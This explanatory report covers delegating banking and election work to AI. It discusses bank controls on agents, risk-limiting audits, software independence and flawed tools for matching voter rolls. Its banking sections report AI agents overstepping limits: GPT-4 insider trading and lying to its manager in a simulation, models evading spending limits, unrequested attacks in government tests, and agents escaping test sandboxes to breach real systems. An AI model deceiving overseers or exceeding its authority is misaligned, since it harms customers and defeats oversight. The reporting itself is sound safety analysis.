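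The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, considers this a reason to keep agents out of bank accounts for now. In a blog post quoted by FedScoop, it argued that one successful attack could empty an account and that the models' training against such attacks is "not nearly good enough". The institute's members also have a commercial reason to keep customers in their own apps. The risk is still real, and trusting an agent's good intentions doesn't protect a customer from it, because the attacker is the one who intends the harm.

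Read-only access would prevent the theft, because the agent couldn't make a payment even if an attacker tricked it. The attacker might still get it to reveal balances and transactions, which would help with a later fraud.

### Barr's four controls

In his Milan speech, Barr said that banking by AI agents would work in the long run only with controls, and he proposed four, according to Infobae:

1. Banks should strictly authenticate agents.
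2. They should explicitly verify the customer's consent to each specific action.
3. Technical limits should restrict what an agent can do.
4. Rules should require agents to respect norms and values.

Authentication deals mainly with agents that have no valid permission. Requiring the customer's consent to each action is the best protection against an agent that exceeds its permission. It would also stop many hijacked agents, provided the customer reads the request and the bank, not the agent, displays it. It would slow a run on deposits too, but customers would lose much of the convenience they wanted from an agent.

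Technical limits reduce the damage whatever the cause, but they have to cap total spending, because an agent limited to £50 per payment can still send £5,000 in 100 payments. BTC-ECHO reported that researchers from Cornell Tech and Yale found nine out of ten AI models they tested could get around their own spending limits. Barr said some models had treated safeguards as obstacles to overcome. A bank should therefore enforce the limits in its own systems, where the agent has no authority to change them.

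The fourth control, that a model respects its owner's values, is the hardest to check because nobody has a test for it as clear as a bank verifying that a payment is under £50. Barr's list is a proposal, and BTC-ECHO added that no regulator yet requires such controls.

### The simulated insider trader

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes the best-known early experiment on whether a financial agent obeys its owner's rules. The researchers, from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had GPT-4 trade shares for an imaginary company, with no real money or people involved.

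The researchers first put the agent under pressure. Its manager wrote that the company was in trouble and needed much better results, the agent's search for promising trades failed, and a colleague predicted a market downturn. Then the agent received a tip about an unannounced merger. Trading on such information is illegal, and the messages made clear that management disapproved of it. After making its decision, the agent had to report to the manager, who then asked directly whether it had known about the merger.

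GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three quarters of the runs. When it did, it hid the real reason from its manager about 90% of the time, and usually repeated the lie when asked. So in roughly two thirds of all runs, it broke the rule and concealed this. Explicitly prohibiting insider trading made the behaviour much rarer but did not eliminate it.

The concealment matters more for a bank than the trade itself. An auditor who read only the agent's reports would have found a lawful explanation for each purchase. The auditor would have needed the original messages to discover the truth, so banks have a strong reason to keep records that the agent can't edit.

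The researchers built the situation to tempt the model, so the 75% figure does not estimate how often a trading agent would break the law in ordinary use. GPT-4 is also obsolete. The experiment showed that a model trained to be honest could behave this way without being told to.

Later work suggests that training can help a great deal. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested models for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information. After they trained OpenAI's o3 to read and reason about principles against such behaviour, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across varied tests. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which by itself made it behave better, so the true improvement may be smaller.

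Newer models do not necessarily stay within their authority better than older ones. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, in a simulated computer network. An early version with some safeguards switched off carried out unrequested attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These rates count completed attacks, so part of the difference may come from Astra's greater skill. They can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 75% because the task was very different.

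### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026 some agents exceeded their authority outside simulations. Digital Journal's *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead* (2026) recounted that in July, OpenAI models escaped their confined test environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

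Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

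The laboratories can partly explain these incidents. OpenAI said the models in the July incident had weaker safeguards than its public products, according to Mediafax's *Băncile americane, în alertă din cauza inteligenței artificiale. Ce riscuri au descoperit*, and Anthropic attributed its breaches to misconfigured tests. These were also tests of hacking skill, so the agents had been told to attack something and erred by attacking the wrong targets. An agent that pays household bills works under very different instructions. No one knows how many test runs ended without incident, so these cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

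The GPT-6.1 Astra case can count in the laboratories' favour, because testing found the problem before the public could use the model. But misconfiguration is a weaker excuse than it may seem, because banks misconfigure their systems too, as Knight Capital did when a technician failed to update one of its eight servers. Owners set boundaries partly in the hope that an agent will stop at them even if somebody has left a gap. In the July incident, hundreds of agents carried on after the technical barrier failed.

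Several large and mid-sized American banks restricted the agents they use in their own operations in response to the incidents, according to Reuters reporting summarised by Mediafax. They shortened how long an agent may work alone, limited its access to passwords and activity logs, and separated test systems from those that handle daily business. Some now give each agent its own digital identity and permissions, much as they would an employee. They have also capped how many operations an agent can perform, and are preparing other ways to process loans and detect fraud in case they have to switch an agent off. Naresh Raheja, a former official at the US bank regulator, said that banks were paying much more attention to monitoring agents after deployment, because they may then behave in ways that the initial tests did not reveal.

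## Why is an accurate vote count not enough?

Suppose a town lets an AI system count its votes and keeps no other record of them. The system correctly reports that the mayor has won by 40 votes out of 10,000. The losing candidate asks how anyone knows the count is right. Officials can tell her that the system did well in tests, but neither she nor they can distinguish this count from an altered one, so nobody can show that the mayor won.

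An election settles a dispute only if the losers accept the result, and they have the strongest reason to doubt it. Officials therefore need evidence that would convince a reasonable person who wanted the other side to win. Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues explain in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) that this is hard because officials must convince the electorate quickly, while keeping every ballot secret, in a contest that some people may try to rig.

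Errors are easier to prove in banking than in elections. A bank customer can compare her statement with her own receipts and prove that a payment is wrong. A voter gets no receipt that shows how she voted, because if she could prove her vote to others, they could bribe or threaten her into voting their way.

### Software independence

*On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposed a standard for this situation. A voting system is software-independent if an unnoticed change or error in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome. The software may still contain mistakes, and hackers may still get into it, but there has to be some way to find out if either changes the winner.

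A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its own memory fails this test. If its software gives every tenth vote to the wrong candidate, the stored votes and the total will agree, and a recount will repeat the error. The same machine passes if it also prints each vote on paper for the voter to check, because a hand count of the paper would give a different total. Hand-marked paper ballots counted by a scanner pass for the same reason.

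Rivest and Wack call a system *strongly* software-independent if officials can also correct the outcome without rerunning the election. Whether they can depends partly on the law. A hand count can identify the right winner if the paper is legally the official ballot, but the town may have to vote again if the law accepts the paper only as a sign that something went wrong.

Rivest and Wack didn't think that even thorough software testing could be enough. They gave the example of a voting system that was supposed to hold 10,000 votes but held only 3,000. Because of the fault, 4,400 votes were lost and officials had to rerun part of the election. A trial with a few hundred practice votes would have missed the fault. Even when a test finds a fault, it doesn't show whether the fault changed the result. Confirming that every machine runs the certified software isn't enough either, because that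 software may itself be wrong.

These problems are worse for a learned model, because nobody can read the rule it follows. But software independence doesn't require anyone to understand the software, so a town could meet the standard with a learned model as easily as with a simple scanner, as long as the town had paper records of the votes.

Paper is the most familiar way to achieve software independence, but some cryptographic systems achieve it without paper ballots. In many of them, a voter who checks has at least an even chance of catching a machine that misrecords her vote. If a machine altered 20 votes and all 20 of those voters checked, the chance that none of them noticed would be at most $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. Most voters can't follow the mathematics, but Rivest and Wack expected people to get used to this, as they have with the encryption that protects websites.

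### Evidence-based elections

Paper records are useful only if someone examines them and nobody has tampered with them first. The statistician Philip Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner used the term "evidence-based elections" for an approach that addresses both problems. Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues write in *Minerva* that such an election needs a well-kept paper trail that voters have verified, a compliance audit and a risk-limiting audit.

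Before a risk-limiting audit, officials carry out a compliance audit. They check that the number of ballots matches the number of people who voted, that the seals on the boxes are intact, and that the records show who had the boxes at every point. Without this step, a risk-limiting audit could confirm the wrong winner with high statistical confidence, because it would compare the machine count with unreliable paper ballots.

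Stark and Wagner wanted the law to regulate voting equipment less and the evidence for election results more. If a learned model counted the votes, this would mean shifting money from certifying each new version to protecting the ballots that can show its count was wrong.

### The German ruling of 2009

About two million Germans voted in the 2005 federal election on computers made by Nedap, a Dutch company. The machines kept the votes only in electronic memory and printed the totals at the end of the day. After two people challenged their use, the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) established that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without expert knowledge.

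The judges reasoned that elections belong to the whole people, so monitoring them is a task for citizens as well as officials. A voter who sees a message that the machine has registered her vote still has to trust the machine. The printed totals were little better, since they only let people check whether the machine had processed as many votes as there were voters. The judges also worried that one software fault could affect every machine at once.

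Officials offered several substitutes for public checking, and the court found none of them sufficient:

- **Official testing and seals.** These take place out of the citizen's sight, and most of them long before the vote.
- **Publishing the source code.** Only specialists can evaluate it.
- **Greater accuracy.** Machines can prevent some human counting errors, but they can do this just as well with a paper record alongside.
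- **Speed.** Germans usually had a preliminary result within hours without machines, and the constitution doesn't require one sooner.

Electronic counting remained legal if voters could check a separate record, such as a printout or a paper ballot that a scanner reads. The judges left open whether some other technology might qualify. Although they ruled the machines unconstitutional, they let the 2005 result stand because, as EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany* (2009) reported, there was no evidence of errors.

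The judges did not consider learned models, but their reasoning suggests that if publishing source code is not enough, publishing the millions of numbers inside a model would help even less. Specialists can't read a rule from those numbers either. A written explanation from the model wouldn't help much, since citizens would have to trust that it described what the model had done. However, under the ruling, citizens must be able to check the count but don't have to understand the machine. A learned model could presumably read German ballots if citizens could examine the same ballots themselves afterwards.

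The German standard is stricter than software independence. A cryptographic voting system could meet Rivest and Wack's definition and still fail in Germany, because checking it properly takes expertise. Few people understand the encryption on their bank accounts either, but a customer will eventually notice missing money, while a voter has no similar way to notice a missing vote.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

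Counting every ballot by hand would provide good evidence, but it is slow and usually unnecessary. A risk-limiting audit is a hand check of randomly drawn paper ballots that limits the chance of confirming a wrong winner. Stark (2022) defines the risk limit as the greatest chance that, if the reported outcome is wrong, the audit will fail to correct it before it becomes final. With a 5% risk limit, the share of certified winners who really lost would be far smaller than 5% if wrong counts are rare to begin with.

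The simplest and most widely tried method comes from Lindeman, Stark and Yates, in *BRAVO*. Suppose the machines report that Ann beat Bob by 55% to 45%, and officials choose a risk limit of 5%. They then follow these steps:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Draw one paper ballot at random, read it, and put it back.
3. If the ballot is for Ann, multiply the score by 1.1, which is twice her reported share. If it is for Bob, multiply by 0.9, which is twice his.
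4. Confirm Ann's win if the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 5%. Otherwise draw another ballot.
5. If the score still hasn't reached 20 after many draws, count all the ballots by hand and let that count decide.

After $a$ ballots for Ann and $b$ for Bob, the score is

$$T = 1.1^{a} \times 0.9^{b}$$

The target is 20 because the score is unlikely to reach it unless Ann really won. If Ann and Bob tied, each draw is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.1 or 0.9. Those average exactly 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, which doesn't grow on average. A gambler who starts such a game with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. If Bob won, the score shrinks on average, so the chance is even lower.

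The table shows what happens to the score if the sample matches the reported result, and if it is evenly split.

| Ballots drawn | Score if the sample splits 55–45 | Score if it splits 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| 300 | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| 600 | 20.2 | 0.05 |

The average number of ballots that officials need, if the reported shares are right, is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{0.55 \ln 1.1 + 0.45 \ln 0.9} \approx 600$$

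This formula doesn't depend on the size of the electorate. On average, about 600 ballots are enough for a city or for a country of 50 million voters, though collecting them across a country means going to many more warehouses. An unlucky sample can take considerably longer.

The margin matters much more. If Ann had won by 50.5% to 49.5%, the multipliers would be 1.01 and 0.99, and officials would need about 60,000 ballots on average. A lead a tenth as large requires a sample about a hundred times as large. In a small election that close, it is easier to count every ballot.

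BRAVO has other limitations. Stark notes that it can't handle samples drawn without putting ballots back, though such sampling would be more efficient and some laws require it. It is also less efficient than a comparison audit, in which officials compare each paper ballot with the machine's record of it. Zagórski and colleagues point out that BRAVO was designed for drawing one ballot at a time, and propose Minerva as a more efficient alternative.

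The arithmetic is the same whether the original count came from a fixed program or a learned model. But people have to choose the sample of ballots in a way that no system can predict or influence, for instance by rolling dice in public. If the AI system that counted the votes also picked the sample, it could pick only ballots it had counted correctly.

Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in the United States in 2017, and all its counties now complete one before certifying a result, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams.

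### Westchester County's scanners

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a large, unplanned test of paper ballots. Scanners across most of Westchester County, north of New York City, rejected them.

The Croton Chronicle's *Westchester County voting problems traced to programming issue, state officials say* (2026) reproduces a statement from the state's Board of Elections explaining the cause. After the county had prepared and tested its equipment, a contest in one municipality changed, and the scanners needed new programming. Staff installed it on the early-voting machines and on the election-day machines in that municipality. The other election-day machines kept the old version and didn't recognise the ballots. Knight Capital had made nearly the same mistake with its servers.

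The county executive, Ken Jenkins, said the failure affected 332 polling places and up to 250,000 ballots. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), relaying CNN's report, described this as a preliminary estimate that the election commission had not confirmed. It may have been much too high. By 6 November staff had scanned 79,447 emergency ballots, according to News 12 Westchester's *Westchester County scans 79,447 emergency ballots as counting continues* (2026). The same day, the county's election commissioners told the local journalist Wilson that about 75,000 ballots were left, according to *Westchester vote count nears end as Nolan awaits fate*. Those figures total about 155,000, although polling places may have scanned other ballots on election day once their machines worked again.

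Voters marked their ballots as usual and put them in emergency bags, which Democrats and Republicans guarded together. News 12 Westchester's *Board of Elections* (2026) reported that the county finished scanning them a week after the election, subject to verification. If the county had used touchscreens without paper, a similar failure might have stopped people from voting at all.

The scanners rejected ballots they could not recognise instead of miscounting them, so the problem was obvious within hours. A learned model designed to interpret any ballot might have produced a plausible total from the wrong layout, and the error could then have been found only by checking the paper ballots.

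The county still lost some trust because of the failure. Several allies of President Trump accused Democrats of stealing the election, but none offered evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump allies accuse Democrats of stealing elections after ballot scanner problems*. Wilson's *Programming error caused glitch in Westchester voting machines* pointed out that the accusation made little sense, because the Democratic candidate for Congress, Cait Conley, needed a huge win in Westchester to beat the Republican incumbent, Mike Lawler. Both campaigns worked with county officials. Lawler conceded even though the final count was delayed, CBS News' *Rep. Mike Lawler calls Cait Conley to concede N.Y.-17 race* (2026) reported. Lawler had the most to gain from disputing the count, so his concession is better evidence than any official's assurance that the process could persuade a loser.

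Some local contests were too close for a small sample to settle. In the village of Bronxville, a referendum stood at 1,332 to 1,303 when Wilson reported on the late count. Under the BRAVO formula, confirming a margin that narrow would take about 50,000 draws on average, nearly 20 times the number of votes cast, so a full hand count would be the only sensible check.

### Hand counts in Wyoming and Texas

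Wyoming lawmakers concerned about vote-counting machines required every county to hand count 5% of the ballots in certain races. All 23 counties confirmed that the machines had counted correctly, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026). Campbell County found ten discrepancies, and its auditors concluded that the hand counters had caused all of them. Errors across the state tended to involve ballots where a voter had marked too many candidates or none.

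The audit was cheap, at about $70 to $500 in each of the four counties that gave figures. But the sample was fixed at 5% of ballots, whatever the margin. In a county with 10,000 ballots, that would be 500 ballots, which is slightly too few on average for a 55–45 county race and far too few for a very close one. A risk-limiting audit would make better use of the same labour.

On 27 October, a week before the election, the Republican Party of Potter County sued to stop certification unless officials hand counted every ballot in all 254 Texas counties. According to FOX 4's *Texas GOP group seeks hand count, block on election certification*, the party argued that "rogue" AI programs could hack voting systems, change the results and hide or destroy the evidence. It didn't claim that any Texas machine had ever miscounted. Democratic groups replied that nobody could accurately hand count millions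 of ballots before the state's deadlines, and Texas Public Radio's *Republicans in Texas Panhandle seek major change to ballot counting process statewide* (2026) estimated that the count could take months.

Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, a Trump appointee, dismissed the case on 24 November. He called the argument "speculation layered on speculation", The Daily Beast's *Trump Judge Humiliates Sore Loser Republicans* reported. He dismissed it because the plaintiffs had not shown a concrete injury, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Republican hand count lawsuit gets tossed*. The dismissal therefore doesn't establish that such an attack is impossible.

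Still, a full hand count is a poor remedy even if you take the threat seriously. An AI program that hacked a scanner could erase the evidence from the software, but it couldn't change the marks on paper in a locked box. Suppose hackers made a candidate with 45% of the vote appear to have 55%. By the same gambling arithmetic, a BRAVO audit would have less than a 1 in 8,000 chance of confirming the false winner. The 5% risk limit describes the worst case, a near tie, and larger thefts are much easier to catch.

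Counting every ballot by hand would also introduce errors, as Campbell County's ten discrepancies suggest. *Evidence-Based Elections* (2020), a law review article, emphasises that no method of counting votes is infallible, and that people can make mistakes or cheat in a hand count too.

The plaintiffs added a better argument on 14 November, when they complained that Texas counties have discretion over how far to investigate discrepancies. Kacsmaryk was "perplexed" by the claim that this gives some votes more weight than others, and the claim looks legally weak. But uneven checks leave voters in some counties with less evidence than voters in others that the count was accurate, and a legislature could fix that without requiring a hand count of millions of ballots.

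### Can everyone check the count without seeing how anyone voted?

The more detail officials publish, the more thoroughly outsiders can check a result. If they publish a record of every ballot, anyone can recount the votes. But publishing these records can be dangerous even though they don't contain names.

In *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot*, Springer (2026) found that a known flaw in some scanners could let people work out from public records how individuals had voted. He tested this on Georgia's May 2026 primary and, in two places he examined closely, could match most early voters to their ballots. Nobody could use the flaw to change votes, and he did not question the results. The flaw had been public since 2022, but until recently only an expert could exploit it. Springer is not a security specialist, and a $20 AI coding tool did the technical work within hours.

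A corrected version of the software has existed since 2023, and many other jurisdictions have installed it. CBS News' *Voting equipment flaw could link Georgia voters to their ballots, experts say* reports that Georgia's officials said the state had not certified or funded the update and that installing it would take months. The officials decided to withhold some records and black out parts of others. One of them, Gabriel Sterling, also doubted that anyone would bother to exploit the flaw, since postal ballots would be an easier way to buy votes. Marilyn Marks, who runs a group that campaigns for election transparency, wanted the state to stop recording the identifying information.

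Marks's argument is stronger. Withholding records stops neighbours from learning how someone voted, but insiders still have that information and everyone else loses the evidence. Repairing the scanners would protect secrecy without withholding the records.

The German judges saw no real conflict between secrecy and public checking, because voters mark their ballots in private and everything after that can be open. Georgia's experience suggests that this is right in principle but easy to get wrong in practice. A state can also reduce the tension by choosing a BRAVO audit, which requires only the paper ballots and the reported totals, so officials don't have to publish a record of each ballot. They would have to draw more ballots than in a comparison audit, but the extra work seems reasonable in all but the closest races.

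### Scanners already count the votes

Defenders of delegation can fairly reply that nearly all American jurisdictions already count votes by computer. If people accept a scanner's total, it may seem odd to refuse a more accurate one from a learned model.

People have good reason to accept a scanner's total only when paper ballots could prove it wrong. The scanner's count stands unless somebody intervenes, but the scanner cannot change the ballots. A learned model could be acceptable under the same arrangement, and it might read untidy marks better. Suppose it misread 160 ballots in a million, the rate implied by the tests Juneja cited. Even if every error moved a vote from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by only 320 votes. An audit could confirm most results without anyone having to explain the errors.

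The Common Dreams article takes the stricter view that a system should never make the final decision on whether a ballot counts if the public can't examine the system's rules and error rates. That is sensible for a smudged ballot in a close race, because people can look at the mark and argue about it publicly, but it seems unnecessary for a clear mark as long as a hand count can overrule the machine.

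Voters must also have marked or checked the paper themselves. Georgia's touchscreens print a ballot for each voter to inspect, but if few voters do, the paper may record the software's mistake. Rivest and Wack warned that a system can quickly become software-dependent if checking is too difficult. Blind voters may need software to read the printout aloud, so they may not get the same protection as other voters. People must also read the audited ballots themselves, because a second copy of the model would probably repeat the first copy's errors.

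Paper ballots also can't protect a vote that never reaches the ballot box. If software wrongly removes a voter from the roll or rejects her signature, auditors have no ballot of hers to sample. And if a digital twin, an AI model of a citizen's political preferences, voted in her place, auditors could confirm that officials had counted its vote correctly but not that she would have voted the same way.

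## How can software decide an election before any vote is counted?

Whoever decides which people may vote and which ballots to accept can change the winner, even if officials count every accepted vote correctly and an audit confirms their count.

Suppose Ann would beat Bob by 50,500 votes to 49,500 if everyone entitled to vote did so. Before the election, software wrongly removes 3,000 of these voters from the rolls, 70% of whom support Ann. She loses 2,100 votes and he loses 900, so Bob wins by 48,600 to 48,400, and a full hand count would confirm his victory. If the 3,000 had split in the same proportion as the whole electorate, Ann would still have won by 970.

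The errors can favour one side without anyone intending it. Renters move more often than homeowners, so their addresses go out of date sooner, and an old government record may still list a naturalised citizen as a foreigner. If these groups vote differently from other voters, errors that mainly affect them can change a close result.

### Why most flagged voters may be eligible

Imagine a roll with 1,000,000 registrations, of which 1,000 are invalid. A program catches 99% of the invalid ones and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the valid ones. It flags 990 invalid entries and 4,995 valid ones, so the share of flagged people who are entitled to vote is

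$$\frac{4{,}995}{990 + 4{,}995} \approx 83\%$$

Although the program classifies more than 99% of the roll correctly, most of the people it flags have valid entries. This is the base-rate problem. Invalid entries are so rare that even a small error rate among the valid ones produces more false alarms than real finds. The table shows what would help, assuming the program catches 99% of invalid entries in every case.

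| Invalid entries in the million | Valid entries wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 990 | 4,995 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 990 | 100 | 9% |
| 50,000 | 0.5% | 49,500 | 4,750 | 9% |

The program is no better in the last row than in the first, but its target is 50 times as common. So a tool may work well for finding voters who have died and badly for finding noncitizens, who are much rarer. A federal check of Georgia's roll listed 42,776 dead registrants and 2,549 noncitizens, according to the Georgia State Election Board's *DHS Report* (2026).

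The harm depends on what officials do with the list. If clerks investigate all 5,985 flagged entries, the program has saved them from examining a million. If they cancel every flagged entry, they remove about five eligible voters for each invalid entry. They could also write to everyone on the list and cancel the registrations of those who don't reply. If 30% of the eligible voters overlooked the letter, about 1,500 would lose their registration, which is more than the 990 invalid entries on the list.

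### Crosscheck and the wrong duplicate

Much of the software for cleaning voter rolls looks for two records that seem to describe the same person. Crosscheck, a programme through which American states compared their rolls, used a fixed rule rather than a learned model, matching records by first name, last name and date of birth. About three million pairs of vote records from the 2012 presidential election shared all three details. After setting aside unreliable records, *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 97% of such pairs belonged to two different people.

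Crosscheck recommended cancelling the older registration when further details, such as the last four digits of the Social Security number, also matched. Indiana's law went further and told local registrars to cancel the older entry on the basis of name and date of birth alone. To see what cancelling the older entry would do, Goel and colleagues examined matches between Iowa and other states. They found 25,987 pairs with the same four digits, which almost certainly belonged to one person. In 2012, people had used these registrations as follows:

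| Registration used to vote | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both | 7 |
| Only the older one | 2,542 |
| Only the other one | 9,430 |
| Neither | 14,008 |

Cancelling the older entry in each pair would have prevented seven double votes while putting 2,542 apparently legitimate votes at risk, or more than 300 for each double vote. The matches were mostly right, but it was a mistake to assume that the older entry was the abandoned one. A voter who moves away and later returns may go back to using her first registration. States also define the registration date differently.

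Some of those 2,542 people would presumably have noticed the cancellation and registered again. Goel and colleagues caution that their states and records were not a random sample, and that double voting may be more common elsewhere. But even if double voting were ten times as common, the rule would put about 36 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote prevented.

### SAVE and citizenship checks

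The US Department of Homeland Security long used its SAVE database mostly to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025 the department added Social Security data and let states search for large numbers of voters at once for free. FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026) describes SAVE as a data-matching program, which makes it more like Crosscheck than a learned model. By January 2026, states had used SAVE to check 49.5 million registrations, and federal officials had referred about 10,000 of them, or one in 5,000, for investigation.

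The recorder of Maricopa County, Arizona, ran more than 61,000 people through SAVE because a state agency had wrongly marked them as having proved their citizenship. SAVE flagged at least 137 of them as noncitizens, 60 of whom had voted, according to ABC15's *Maricopa County signed agreement with DHS to check voters' citizenship, documents show*. County detectives spent months investigating those 60 and found that 52 were citizens, as Hupka reported in *52 out of 60 voters flagged as noncitizens in key Arizona county* (2026).

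About 87% of the flags on people who had voted were therefore wrong. Yet SAVE had flagged only about 0.2% of the people it checked, so it was right about nearly everyone. The detectives also confirmed eight noncitizens, whom the county might never have found by hand.

Many of the errors involve naturalised citizens, because SAVE does not always pick up a change of status. In Boone County, Missouri, it flagged 74 voters, and more than half turned out to be citizens. When the county clerk, Brianna Lennon, looked up the second person on the list, she found that one of her staff had helped him register at his naturalisation ceremony. ProPublica's *Not ready for prime time* (2026), an investigation with The Texas Tribune, found that SAVE had wrongly flagged hundreds of voters across Missouri.

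In Missouri and Texas, officials made the decisions, but they relied heavily on the flags. Missouri told counties to block flagged voters temporarily before anyone had confirmed the results. Texas told counties to demand proof of citizenship and remove people who did not respond, and ProPublica identified at least 87 misflagged voters there. Local clerks caught errors by checking their own paperwork, and Homeland Security sent corrections to at least five states.

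In Georgia, most of the roughly 2,500 people the department called noncitizen voters had applied to register but were "pending" while the state investigated their citizenship, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (2026). Only about 150 had ever voted, in a state with 8.1 million registered voters. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, still wants every state to have access to SAVE. Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, calls it a good but incomplete tool, and expects errors whenever an office uses it to screen a huge list.

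Some noncitizens do vote, as supporters of these checks say. But Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026) reports only 125 cases that officials had established or referred for investigation in Texas and Maricopa County, out of more than 20 million registered voters. At a rate that low, officials need to investigate each flag before acting on it.

### EagleAI and mass challenges in Georgia

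Private citizens can use matching software too. Rick Richards, a retired doctor in Georgia, created EagleAI, which compares the voter roll with public data such as obituaries, property records and changes of address, then lists voters whose eligibility someone could challenge. Despite its name, EagleAI may not use AI. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for voting rights, says it performs "simple list matching".

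Since 2021, Georgia law has allowed a voter to challenge any number of other voters in the same county. County election boards decide each case. The Associated Press' *Republicans challenge more than 63,000 voters in Georgia, but few removed* surveyed 45 counties before the 2024 election and found that boards had removed or placed in "challenged" status fewer than 800 of the more than 63,000 voters challenged. Voters in that status had to prove their residence to vote. EagleAI was only one of the tools challengers used. ProPublica found that a small group of people had filed about 89,000 challenges, most of the state's total since the 2021 law.

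Human review stopped almost all of these removals, but that doesn't prove the lists were wrong. Most of the people challenged seem to have moved from their listed addresses. Federal law generally requires officials to write to a voter who has moved and, if there is no reply, wait through two federal elections before cancelling the registration. The county boards' rejections therefore reflect the law as well as the quality of the data. Mike Coan, who then ran the State Election Board's staff, accused counties of dismissing thousands of challenges arbitrarily and called the challengers' work "a free public service".

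Even failed challenges take up officials' time. Columbia County, where Richards lives, received a challenge to about 6,800 voters in 2020. If a clerk needed ten minutes per name, researching the list would take more than 1,100 hours, over half a working year. This is why some county officials wanted EagleAI themselves. Larry Wiggins, a member of the county's election board, said the software would put the data for researching a challenge on one screen, according to 404 Media's *Inside the Plan to Use AI to Purge Voter Rolls*.

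*New software is designed to challenge voter rolls* (The Current, 2024) pointed out that a county could use EagleAI to check a list of challenged voters that came from EagleAI. If an out-of-date property record put a voter on the list, the same record would seem to confirm the challenge. Columbia County paid for a one-year contract but never used the software. Its election director, Nancy Gay, said staff had run out of time to train on it.

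As a sensible safeguard, Gay had planned for the county to write to people who appeared to have moved away and leave their registrations alone if they didn't reply. In Texas, failure to reply led to removal, so a wrongly flagged citizen could lose her registration by missing a letter.

Richards now promotes a successor called ELLY. Anne Dover, the elections director in Cherokee County, tested it and found that it flagged her spouse as a possible double voter and a board member's living wife as possibly dead, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia election board promotes new voter-roll tool ahead of midterms* (2026). ELLY lacks full birth dates and Social Security numbers, which would help it tell people apart. Richards acknowledges false positives and says the tool only shows discrepancies for officials to judge. But an investigator for the State Election Board sent about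 220 of its flags to Chatham County with the instruction "PLEASE INVESTIGATE ALL".

### North Carolina's signature test

A registered voter can still lose her vote if an official decides that she did not sign her postal ballot. Juneja found election offices using AI to check these signatures, among other tasks. In 2024, ten North Carolina counties tested software that compared the signature on each ballot envelope with one on file. The test did not affect whether any ballot counted.

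Karen Brinson Bell, who then ran the State Board of Elections, set out the procedure in *Numbered Memo 2024-04* (2024). If the software found a match, nobody reviewed the signature again. If not, the county board compared the signatures in an open meeting and voted. To reject one, the board had to find beyond a reasonable doubt that it differed in multiple obvious ways from every signature on file and that the differences had no reasonable explanation. The software could therefore accept a signature without human review, but only the board could reject one.

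Carolina Public Press reported that the software failed to match 239 of the 2,235 signatures, almost 11%, and that people disagreed with it about all but six of them. In Rowan County it flagged 24, and one remained in doubt after review. The voters it flagged there had an average age of 67, and the county's elections director said their handwriting had mostly become shakier. Some signatures on file also came from electronic pads, which made them harder to compare with ink on paper.

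If the software had made the final decision, it would have rejected 233 ballots that human reviewers accepted. That is strong evidence against letting it reject ballots by itself, but the pilot provided much less evidence about forgeries. Nobody reviewed the 1,996 signatures the software accepted, so any forgery among them would have gone unnoticed. The reviewers also started by presuming that each signature was genuine, which protects voters but may let some forgeries through.

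The State Board chose how closely two signatures had to match. A looser setting would have produced fewer false alarms but made forgeries easier to pass, so choosing the setting means deciding whose ballots to risk losing. In a full election, that setting could affect more votes than any single decision by a county board.

Local officials disagreed about the results. Bertie County's director was glad to have a head start on a process that might become permanent, but her counterpart in Halifax County wanted more testing first. Jay DeLancy, an election-integrity campaigner who had urged lawmakers to fund signature verification in 2018, changed his mind after reading the results. The pilot cost more than $450,000, or about $200 per ballot, but most of that paid for equipment counties could reuse.

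### Why election offices want help

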